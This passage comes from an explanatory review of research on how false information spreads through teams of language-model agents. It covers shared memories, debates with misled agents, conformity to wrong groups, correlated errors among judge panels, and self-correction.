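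Li and colleagues conclude that write-back mainly adds agreement to false claims already in the documents. Even that may overstate the effect for Opus. With access to the memory, its agents made about 500 proposals, of which 28 asserted the false claim and 119 the true one. The other 350 or so asserted neither, and included hedges, questions and comments on the evidence. Much of the extra text was therefore discussion, some of which may have been useful.

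The test could also have missed errors that changed form. In the payment-service example, the ten-hour estimate was false but didn't include the invented request limit, so this kind of grading might not have counted it. The benchmark's agents also had little reason to produce such entries, because they were collecting facts, not planning a schedule or calculating a budget.

Li and colleagues also did not repeat the Llama runs without access to memory, although Llama was the model most likely to show a strong effect. When every proposal entered the shared memory, Llama agents made an average of 7.4 false proposals per scenario, while the other models made between 0.6 and 0.8. Without the missing runs, it isn't clear how many of Llama's false proposals came from rereading the memory.

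The rule admitted everything, so extra agreement couldn't help a false claim get in. Agreement might help under a rule that counts supporters, and it might also influence a reader choosing between conflicting entries. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, using notes that were all true but pointed to different conclusions. In one task, a model had to use notes from a four-agent discussion to choose a supplier of hospital scanners. Each note began with the names of the agents that had stated it. Together, the notes favoured one supplier, but some made a competitor look better.

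When all four agents had stated the misleading notes and only one had stated each useful note, removing the agents' names from the notes raised accuracy by 13 to 24 percentage points in the three models tested. One DeepSeek model improved from 73% to 97%. The researchers had given the same misleading notes to all four agents, so the names were not evidence that the notes were true. When the useful notes had more names instead, removing the names lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy by 11 points. Write-back could therefore do harm without adding new errors if it attaches more names to an existing false entry.

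### Invented facts and real notes

In Li and colleagues' scenarios, an agent that proposes Maro Dain as the new head has reported its document correctly. The benchmark is therefore closer to the false notice in the six frameworks than to the Village's contact list, which no document mentioned. A rule requiring a supporting document would admit the claim about Dain but would probably have kept out the contact list, unless o3 had also produced a document to support it.

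The benchmark also provides little evidence about how well a team recovers. The shared memory allowed entries to be disputed, downgraded or replaced in every round, but none of the rules used these options, so all 1,695 false entries stayed in place. Nearly every scenario that went wrong did so in the first two rounds, which would have left time for a correction.

Qi and colleagues studied real notes rather than invented facts. They collected 120 candidate notes from their own project's reports and from 79 recorded agent runs, and people judged 44% of them unsafe to store. The table shows the results of different storage rules. The error rate is the share of automatically stored notes that were unsafe, and the last column shows how many candidates a person would have had to review.

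| Rule | Error rate | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Store every candidate | 44% | 0% |
| Count sources and check where the note applies | 37% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 10% | 38% |
| Review every note without independent support | 3% | 49% |
| Weigh dependence, counterevidence and scope | 3% | 69% |

The two safest rules relied heavily on human reviewers. The more elaborate one stored only 45% of the good notes automatically, while the simpler one stored 88%. Li and colleagues also tested the simpler rule in their benchmark, but they had no human reviewers, so the rule could only keep doubtful claims out. In that benchmark, it performed about as well as the rule requiring two independent sources.

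Qi and colleagues examined 133 candidate notes from coding agents on other projects, chosen because they were especially important or doubtful. Human reviewers approved none for automatic storage. Eleven had passed an automated verification step, but the apparent evidence for them was mostly routine test output, warnings, file listings or the agent's own account of its debugging. The two reviewers initially agreed on only 59% of the decisions, and most disagreements were over whether to reject a note or send it for further review. Because the researchers selected difficult cases, the result doesn't show how many ordinary notes are safe.

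Many of these notes were unsuitable because they applied to only one task. For example, a note that a program passes its tests is out of date once somebody changes the program, so a later agent would need to run the tests again.

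## Debates in which some agents have read a false passage

In a debate, agents that never saw a false entry can object to it before the group settles on an answer, whereas an agent that finds one in a memory store usually has to judge it alone. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how much this helps. They had three agents debate a question after one, two or all three had read a false passage about it. None was told to deceive. With one misled agent, the group did no better than three agents that voted without talking, and often did worse. Discussion helped mainly when most of the group was misled.

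### The questions and the false passages

The questions came from three existing tests. In WinoGrande, agents use common sense to choose which of two options fits a blank in a sentence. In ETHICS, they judge whether most people would consider an everyday act ethical. In Complex Web Questions, they have to combine facts, for example to work out that Cambodia is the country that borders Vietnam and has the calling code 855.

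For each question, the model Llama 3.3 70B wrote a false fact that might lead a reader to a wrong answer. According to the passage in the Vietnam example, a cultural exchange between Vietnam and the country with code 856 often confuses travellers about the two countries' codes. Code 856 belongs to Laos, which borders Vietnam.

Becker and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 and two other open-weight models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Reading the false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. Extra text alone did little harm, since unrelated passages and empty filler changed accuracy by at most six points in all but one case. The exception was GLM-4.7-Flash, which lost 19 points on ETHICS after reading a false passage written for another question. It also made little difference whether the passage was a plain statement, a rumour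 or a conspiracy theory.

For the debates, the researchers kept only the 395 questions whose passage, according to two judge models, clearly supported a wrong answer. On ETHICS, these passages lowered a single agent's score by 57 to 81 points, compared with 27 to 43 points for the full set. The debate results therefore apply to unusually misleading text, and an ordinary mistake in a colleague's notes may do less damage.

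### How the agents debated

The three agents in a debate were copies of one model and spoke in the same order every round. The first speaker proposed an answer. Each later speaker read the current answer and the recent messages, then either agreed or explained its objection and offered a better answer. A misled agent had the false passage in its role description, so it saw the passage every time it spoke. Nobody told it that the passage might be wrong. The other agents learned about the passage only if it came up in the discussion.

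The researchers determined the group's answer in two ways. Under voting, the agents stated their final answers after the third round and voted anonymously on those answers. A tie led to another round, up to five. Under what Becker and colleagues call consensus, the group's answer was the one the last speaker held at the end, even if the others disagreed.

### Why the comparison group must also read the passage

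On the ETHICS questions, a GPT-OSS agent that had read the false passage and answered alone was right 32% of the time. Debates that included one such agent ended in the right answer 73% of the time. This difference does not by itself show that the other agents persuaded that agent to change its answer.

Two of the three agents had never read the false passage, and such an agent was right 86% of the time on its own. If all three answered separately and took a majority vote, both unexposed agents would be right 74% of the time (0.86²). In another 8% of cases, only one of them would be right, but the misled agent would agree with it. The majority should therefore be right about 82% of the time without any discussion. When Becker and colleagues ran this vote, it was right 85% of the time, so the debate had made the group less accurate.

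In an exposure-matched baseline, as many agents see the false information as in the debate, but the agents do not communicate. Without this baseline, a researcher can't tell whether a group resisted an error by discussing it or because enough of its agents had never seen it.

| Agents that read the false passage | Separate answers, then a vote | Debate, then a vote | Debate, last speaker's answer |
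|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 89% | 89% |
| One | 85% | 73% | 65% |
| Two | 39% | 53% | 52% |
| Three | 30% | 43% | 43% |

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-OSS on the ETHICS questions. The other models and tasks mostly followed the same pattern. With one misled agent, debate followed by a vote did not significantly beat the separate vote in any of the nine combinations of model and task. On ETHICS, it scored 7 to 12 points lower for all three models.

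When two or three agents were misled, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS did better on every task if the agents debated than if they voted separately. The gain was as large as 24 points when the debate was decided by vote and 29 when it was decided by consensus. Llama 3.3 gained from debate on ETHICS, and on Complex Web Questions when all three agents were misled, but it did about seven points worse on WinoGrande.

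It makes sense that debate helps when two of the three agents are misled, because the third can object in a debate but would usually be outvoted if the agents voted separately. The gain when all three are misled is more surprising. Some of these agents still reach the right answer, and they may persuade the others. The prompts may also have contributed, because the passage was part of an agent's role description in the debates but came at the end of the question in the separate vote, where it may have had more influence.

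Even with this gain, a debate among three misled agents was 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had not read the false passage. Debate also used 10,000 to 50,000 tokens per question, compared with 900 to 4,800 for the separate vote. When no agent had read a false passage, debate changed accuracy by no more than four points.

True information spread more easily than false information in some of the debates. On WinoGrande, giving one agent a helpful true passage produced 48% to 81% of the improvement from giving it to all three, while misleading one agent produced 25% to 28% of the damage from misleading all three. But the improvement was small, at five to eight points when all three agents were informed, and true information did not show this advantage with GLM-4.7 on Complex Web Questions.

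### How one agent's mistake reached the others

A misled agent might spread its answer because it argues more convincingly than the others. To test this, Becker and colleagues measured how often, when two agents disagreed, one adopted the other's answer in the next round.

The misled agent was not especially convincing. Unexposed agents that disagreed with it in the first round switched to its answer in 10% to 32% of cases. When two unexposed agents disagreed, one switched to the other's answer in 26% to 71% of cases. The difference is partly because an unexposed agent that disagrees with another is usually right.

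But the misled agent disagreed with its peers much more often, in 50% to 93% of pairs, compared with 7% to 39% for an unexposed agent. Suppose the misled agent disagrees with a peer 80% of the time and persuades the peer in a quarter of those cases. It then changes the peer's answer 20% of the time. An unexposed agent that disagrees 15% of the time and persuades the peer in half of those cases changes the answer only 7.5% of the time. The misled agent has more influence even though it is less likely to persuade a peer in any one disagreement.

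Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Unexposed agents adopted the misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Part of this difference probably comes from how the researchers counted agents that disagreed with the misled agent at the end of a round. When the misled agent spoke first, those agents had already read its answer and rejected it. When it spoke last, they had not yet seen its answer, so some of them would have been easy to persuade.

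The misled agents also learned from the others. On ETHICS, the share of misled agents that gave the wrong answer fell from 53–64% in the first round to 31–47% in the third, while the share of unexposed agents that gave it rose from 16% to 26–31%. Since there were two unexposed agents for every misled one, the total number of wrong answers hardly changed.

Discussion can make majority votes less accurate even when it reduces the number of wrong agents. Suppose ten groups of three each start with one wrong agent, so all ten would vote correctly. After discussion, three groups agree on the wrong answer and seven on the right one. The number of wrong agents has fallen from ten to nine, but three groups now vote incorrectly. Voting without discussion did well with one misled agent because that agent's error stayed in the minority.

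### When to vote and when to trust the last speaker

When one agent was misled, the three models scored 7 to 13 points higher on ETHICS with voting than with consensus, which takes the last speaker's answer. GPT-OSS also scored six points higher with voting on WinoGrande. Consensus failed mainly in debates where the misled agent spoke last and so decided the result by itself.

When all three agents were misled, consensus was between about as accurate as voting and nine points more accurate. Becker and colleagues suggest that this is because the last speaker can weigh the whole exchange, whereas a vote only counts the final answers and so gives the wrong result if most agents are still wrong.

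The advice to vote when a minority is misled therefore has some support but did not hold in larger groups. In WinoGrande debates with five agents, consensus was at least as accurate as voting in all but two of the 18 combinations of model and number of misled agents. For GLM-4.7, this was largely because the scoring software couldn't read many of the model's final answers, which counted as lost votes. A misled agent was also less likely to speak last in a group of five.

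It is rarely possible to tell how many of a team's agents are misled, but it may be possible to tell which ones have read outside material. If so, an agent that hasn't can be given the last word. Voting can also produce the right answer even if the misled agents keep their wrong ones. In the five-agent debates, only 10% to 36% of the misled agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one, so the unexposed agents usually won the vote by outnumbering them.

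### A warning before the debate and a verifier after it

Becker and colleagues added a sentence to every agent's instructions, warning that any extra information given to participants might be wrong and telling agents to check it against their own knowledge and the task. With three misled agents, the warning significantly raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. With one misled agent, it raised accuracy under voting by six to ten points for all three models on WinoGrande and for GPT-OSS on ETHICS, although GLM-4.7's gain on WinoGrande could have been due to chance.

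A warning could also make agents reject good information, so the researchers repeated the test with true passages and with no passage. Under voting, accuracy never changed by a statistically significant amount. Under consensus, the only clear harm was a seven-point drop in accuracy for GLM-4.7 on WinoGrande when no agent had read a passage. The warning is therefore a reasonable default for agents that read outside material. In *Mind Viruses*, an Anthropic study of ideas that spread themselves from agent to agent, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) also found that a short warning protected agents almost completely.

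Still, the warning recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Under voting, it helped GPT-OSS on WinoGrande most, raising accuracy from 48% to 65%, compared with 85% when no agent had read the false passage. The warning also relies on the agents knowing something relevant. A model can check a misleading WinoGrande passage against common sense, but an agent that distrusts a note about a private fact needs another source to check it against.

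The researchers also tested a verifier, another agent that read the finished debate and listed claims that the question did not support. The debaters received this list just before they gave their final answers and voted. Adding the verifier changed between 2% and 25% of the final answers, depending on the model and task, but did not measurably improve accuracy for any combination of the two. On ETHICS, accuracy fell by seven points for Llama 3.3 and eight for GLM-4.7.

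Becker and colleagues think the list came too late, because the agents had already stated and defended their answers. The verifier's task may also have been a poor fit for these questions. The question about Vietnam's neighbours doesn't state which country has the code 855, so a verifier looking for unsupported claims would list "Cambodia's code is 855" along with any false claim about Laos. It could call a claim plausible or doubtful, but only from the model's own knowledge. The verifier was tested only in debates with one misled agent, when there was less damage to repair. A verifier that looked up the disputed fact early in the debate might do better.

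### From a debate to a memory

A debate has two advantages over a persistent record. Agents can see each other's arguments, so they can respond to a bad one before the group decides. A debate also ends, and in these debates an answer that lost the vote had no effect on the next question.

An agent reading a memory store may find a conclusion without the argument that led to it. An objection helps only if the agent also finds the objection, so a false entry can mislead agents that join the project long after someone has refuted it. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, a reader that found one false claim and no competing claim almost always repeated it.

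Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, studied what happens when an agent carries a discussion into its memory. They call the resulting error a Mandela effect, after the many people who remember Nelson Mandela dying in prison in the 1980s, although he lived until 2013.

The researchers first asked an agent a multiple-choice question with no other participants. They then showed it a discussion in which every other participant argued for the same wrong answer, and asked the question again. In some runs the others just agreed with one another. In others they had roles, including an expert who endorsed the wrong answer and a doubter who came to accept it. The researchers scripted these discussions, so the groups were not making honest mistakes. But the agent did not know this, and an honest group with a shared misconception could look much the same to it.

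To test memory, Xu and colleagues had the agent write a short summary of the discussion and its own thinking. They then asked it the question again in a new conversation that contained the summary but not the discussion. They call this long-term memory, although the agent writes only one summary and rereads it once.

When asked alone how many tails humans have, an agent correctly answered that they have none. It gave the same answer after several participants argued that humans have three hidden tails, and it dismissed their claims as speculation in its notes. After the discussion with roles, it answered "three". It wrote in its notes that humans have no visible tails but that the "collective expert testimony" was strong, and it answered "three" again when it reread them. The agent had kept the group's agreement in its notes as a reason to believe the claim, much as the Village agents kept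 Heifer's supposed validation.

### Which models kept the false answer

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 4,838 questions about subjects including history, common misconceptions and sport. Their main measure is the share of an agent's correct answers that become wrong after the discussion. If an agent gets 80 questions right alone and then changes 20 of those to wrong answers, the figure is 25%. The table gives this figure for eight of the models.

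| Model | Others simply agree, asked at once | Others simply agree, asked from notes | Others have roles, asked at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 27% | 3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 34% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 22% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 61% | 43% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 48% | 69% |

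The table leaves out the results from notes after discussions with roles because the published figures are inconsistent. GPT-5, for example, got 18% of the questions wrong when answering alone and supposedly lost only 2% of its correct answers, yet its published error rate is 39%.

When the others simply agreed, 12 of the 13 models lost fewer correct answers if they worked from notes. Writing notes may have helped by giving the agent a chance to reconsider, since an agent asked at once had to name an option and add nothing else. This seems more likely than memory decay, the explanation Xu and colleagues give, because a model's notes don't fade between conversations and no real time had to pass. Forgetting also would not explain why GPT-5 had a lower error rate when working from its notes (14%) than it had alone (18%). The exception among the 13 models was Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama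 model in the test, whose notes seem to have made the false answer more convincing.

Many false answers still lasted. GPT-4o lost 46% of its correct answers when asked immediately and 37% when answering from its notes. Larger models weren't always safer. The three Qwen3 models range from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All three lost between 67% and 69% of their correct answers when the other agents simply agreed and the question came immediately. All 13 models are more than a year old, so current models may resist better, as GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet did.

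Knowing a subject well did little to protect models from the other agents' errors. On general-knowledge questions, models answering alone were wrong only 9% of the time, but they lost 48% of their correct answers when the other agents agreed on a wrong one. Nine of the 13 models lost more correct answers when the other agents played roles, while the remaining four, including DeepSeek-V3.1, lost more when the others simply agreed.

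GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku also lost more of their correct answers in larger groups, from about 37% with one other participant to about 56% with seven, after which the figure levelled off. Larger groups also gave the models more misleading text to read, so the increase could be due to more agents agreeing, to their additional arguments, or to both.

In discussions with roles, the effect peaked at six participants and then declined. With nine or more, the agents made fewer errors than they had alone. Xu and colleagues think that such a large and well-coordinated group made the agents suspicious. If so, the agents may have used the group's wrong answer as a clue to which option to avoid. However, the script also changed at nine participants. In groups of five to eight, the doubter who changed its mind spoke last, but in larger groups, agents that merely agreed spoke after the doubter.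 The decline began before the group size reached nine, so the script change can explain only part of it.

### Teaching agents to resist a wrong group

Xu and colleagues tested two sets of instructions for resisting the group. The first told the agent to answer from its own knowledge before changing its mind, and to change it only for a very strong argument. The second told it to examine the conversation for signs of coordinated persuasion. When the other agents simply agreed, GPT-4o's losses fell from 46% to 18% with the first set and to 27% with the second. When the other agents had roles, its losses fell from 56% to 17% and 25%, respectively. On medical exam questions, the first set cut GPT-4o-mini's losses from 42% to 15% when the other agents had roles.

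Both instructions could do harm in an honest team, where agreement is often a sign that the answer is right. The published tests of these instructions cover only groups that were wrong, whereas Becker and colleagues also tested their warning with true passages.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist, using 1,000 examples in which an agent held out against a wrong group. Its losses to a wrong group with roles fell from 99% to 18%. They also tested the trained model with groups that argued for the right answer. Because it had learned to reject whatever the others said, it abandoned 38.5% of the answers it had got right alone.

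Adding 1,000 examples in which the group was helpful largely stopped the model from rejecting good advice. The new model lost 21.5% of its correct answers when the group was wrong, slightly more than before, but only 1.1% when the group was right. On a test that used only wrong groups, the earlier model would have scored slightly better despite this flaw.

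## How many independent checks a panel of models provides

In Becker and colleagues' debates, agents that had not read the false passage could usually outvote the one that had. A majority protects a group in this way only if its members don't independently make the same mistake. Language models often do, and different models get the same items wrong more often than they would by chance. Because their errors are correlated in this way, nine agents that approve an entry in a shared record may provide much less evidence than nine independent checks.

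### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this with nine models from seven families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged 1,000 items from each of four tests. In MNLI and SNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, it picks the better of two hypotheses about a short situation. For these three tests, 100 people labelled every item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the most common human label. In RewardBench, the model picks the better of two chatbot answers.

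To turn correlation into a number of votes, give each judge a 1 when it is wrong and a 0 when it is right. If one judge's score has variance v, the average score of n judges has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, where r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average of m independent judges would have variance v/m. The two are equal when m is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number of votes from n judges with correlation r is n / (1 + (n − 1) × r). It equals n when r is 0, and 1 when r is 1. Kohli uses this formula, which comes from survey statistics. For nine judges and the RewardBench correlation of 0.44, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or 1.99. The other tests gave slightly lower correlations.

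| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best judge's accuracy | Predicted accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

More judges of the same kind would hardly help. As n grows, the effective number of votes approaches 1/r, so a hundred judges with the MNLI correlation would amount to about 2.5 votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. With one exception, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. The exception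 was an unstable method that did better on one test but worse than a plain vote on another.

Some of this correlation could arise because some items are hard. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed about equally. This shuffling reduced the MNLI correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, so difficulty for people explains little of it. A bigger problem is that the human label may not be the right answer. All nine judges disagreed with the human label on 51 MNLI items, but on 22 of those fewer than half of the people had chosen that label. Still, on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges provided only 2.67 effective votes.

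The comparison with the best judge is also slightly unfair to the panel, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify that judge. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so a team that didn't know which model to trust would have gained about 4.5 percentage points by taking a vote.

### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

Correlation shows whether two models tend to fail on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer. The difference matters in a vote, because two judges that give the right answer outvote three that each give a different wrong one. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across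 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, so it doesn't necessarily mean that these models share more misconceptions. When the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger part of the apparent errors of a model that makes few real ones.

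Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench items. Their average accuracy was 92% and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges amounted to 1.41 independent votes. Five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.20 and amounted to 2.77 independent votes, but their average accuracy was 66%. The majority vote of the three-model panel was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the five-model panel. The effective number of votes is therefore a poor way to choose a panel unless the candidates are about equally accurate.

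A standard identity shows why. According to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims. Two checkers that each accept 8% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.56, will both accept 4.8% of them. That is over seven times the 0.6% expected if they were independent. But two checkers that accept 34%, with a correlation of 0.20, will both accept 16%. The stronger pair's errors are much more alike, yet it lets through far fewer false claims.

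### What different model families remove

Suppose three agents all approve the false entry that lists a limit of 100 requests a minute for the payment service. Their agreement could have different causes, each needing a different remedy. They may have learned from similar training data that such services usually have limits, they may be copies of one model, or they may all have read the same outdated page.

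Using models from different families reduces the errors that come from shared training, but usually not by much. In Kohli's MNLI results, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the closest at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product data, reports a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues found no such reduction among their strongest judges, where the correlation was 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different companies.

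Lower correlation may also bring little practical benefit. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so choosing accurate checkers mattered more than choosing different families.

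Different model families look more useful when one model checks another's work. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), models solved problems and then judged solutions from themselves, from models in the same family and from models in other families. The gain in accuracy, from the solver's answers overall to the accepted ones, was largest when the checker came from another family and smallest when a model judged its own work. Checkers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions that resembled their own. However, the gains were smaller for factual recall than for maths and logic puzzles, where an answer is often easier to check than to find. Checking a recalled fact requires knowledge of that fact, so a checker from another family may help less with the factual statements that fill many shared records.

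### What fresh contexts remove

Two copies of one model share all of their training. In an extreme example from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running on the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the missions, but both failed on 36.3%. They worked in series, so the first agent's output may have caused some of the second's failures. Even for agents from different vendors working in parallel, the odds that one failed were about 18 times higher when the other had failed.

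Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated answers from one model with answers from six models of similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 for the mixed group. By the formula for effective votes, three answers are equivalent to 1.15 independent votes for the single model and 1.63 for the mixed group. The mixed group was about 2.7 percentage points more accurate with three answers, but its advantage was smaller and no longer statistically significant on a set of maths problems.

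Giving each copy a fresh context removes only the influence of the conversation that produced the work. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. Reviewers that saw only the finished work scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors a reviewer finds with the share of its objections that are correct. A second review in the original session scored significantly lower, at 21.7%. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, close enough to 28.6% that the difference could be due to chance.

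A copy can still catch mistakes that the original missed. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can concentrate on one claim, compare several attempts and follow a list of checks learned from earlier failures. If the checker uses a tool to open the payment service's documentation, it gains evidence the author may not have used, which a fresh context alone would not provide.

### What separate evidence removes

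If every reader reads the same mistaken document, using a new context or a different model does not correct the mistake unless one of the readers already knows the document is wrong. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, tested how much repeated readings of one document add. A small model read slightly inaccurate memos about fictional companies and had to calculate each company's revenue from three figures. Bara combined several reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, treating the reports as independent.

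With one report, the interval contained the true revenue 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, this fell to 26%, because the interval had shrunk much more than the error. The figure was 40% for 16 reports on one memo and 93% for 16 reports that were each on a separate memo.

Based on Bara's estimates, about 33% of the variance in a single report's error came from the memo, 48% from misreadings that repeated readings shared, and 19% from misreadings that varied between readings. Having more copies of the model read the memo can average out only the last 19%. Different models might reduce the shared misreadings, but Bara tested only one. Using separate memos reduced the error from both inaccurate memos and shared misreadings, because the model's arithmetic mistakes on one memo did not carry over to the next.

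Separate evidence also helped agents forecast real events. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had three copies of GPT-5.4 mini discuss 250 questions from a prediction market. In one version, all three read every document. In the other, all three read the same half of the documents, and each read a different part of the rest. The forecasts' average squared error, where lower is better, was 0.182 when the agents read everything and 0.165 when they divided the documents. Giving every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes, would have scored 0.178.

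When the agents had read the same documents, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of their disagreement and left their errors almost perfectly correlated. Having the agents read everything but exchange only arguments and citations, without their probabilities, worked as well on these questions as dividing the documents among them. Both methods scored 0.165, where lower is better. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents worked better, scoring 0.221 compared with 0.243.

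Documents with different titles can come from the same source, as the reworded copies in Li, Wang and colleagues' shared memory did. A team of agents that divides up its reading may therefore have less independent evidence than the number of documents suggests.

### When a mixed panel beats its best member

Correlated judges can still be worth combining. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), models evaluated the reasoning in other models' solutions and then deliberated. Juries of open-weight models scored 10.8 to 15.4 points above their best member. A jury of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored 8 points above Opus, its best member.

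These results conflict with Kohli's, but the panels differed in two ways that probably matter. The jurors could respond to each other's arguments, whereas Kohli's judges only voted. The members' accuracy also matters. Chen tested all 455 groups of three from 15 models of unequal quality. On difficult questions, the majority was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Mixing models helped only when Chen matched them for accuracy.

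Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number of votes on RewardBench from 1.88 to 3.83. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. The mixed panel did better on a safety test where the strong models had less of an advantage, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%, though that test had only 300 items.

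A panel's vote cannot choose the correct answer if no model in the panel gives it. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger pool failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Faults in the answer key or the automatic grading may account for some of these failures. On a set of science questions, the models never all failed together when they were given answer options, but they all failed on 10 of 79 without the options. An agent that writes a fact into a shared record normally has no list of options, so the result without options is more relevant.

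### Finding shared errors without an answer key

A team can't calculate these correlations from its own votes unless it knows some of the right answers. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) explains that a team can't reliably find correlated errors by looking for agents that often depart from the majority together. If the agents with correlated errors are the majority, this method counts their shared mistakes as correct. Hossain and colleagues instead recommend testing the panel on a small set of trusted examples, and their own methods needed about 100.

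Gorbett and colleagues describe a partial test for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The test is to ask two models separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "the service limits requests" and "the service does not limit requests". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their text answers. It can't expose a shared error when both models consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, as agents that all believe in the invented limit would.

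## A single agent checking its own work compared with a team

An agent rereading its own work is in nearly the same position as when it made the mistake. If the agent that invented the payment service's request limit rereads its note, it has the same training, the same context and often the same reasons for finding the figure plausible. Other agents can do better only if they have something the first agent lacks.

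### How one agent misleads itself

A language model writes one token at a time, and whatever it has written becomes part of the context for the next token. An early mistake can therefore lead to further mistakes that support it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models nearly always wrote "yes" or "no" before doing any reasoning, and then justified that answer. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not a prime number because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

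The researchers then asked the same model about each false justification in a new session. ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. In most cases, then, the model could recognise the claim as false but had still made it, apparently to stay consistent with its first word. Both models are long out of date, and the researchers picked questions to provoke the problem. Later experiments on self-correction still use much the same comparison.

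In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied longer tasks. They gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

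The length of the conversation or the model's earlier errors might have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier totals with a history containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

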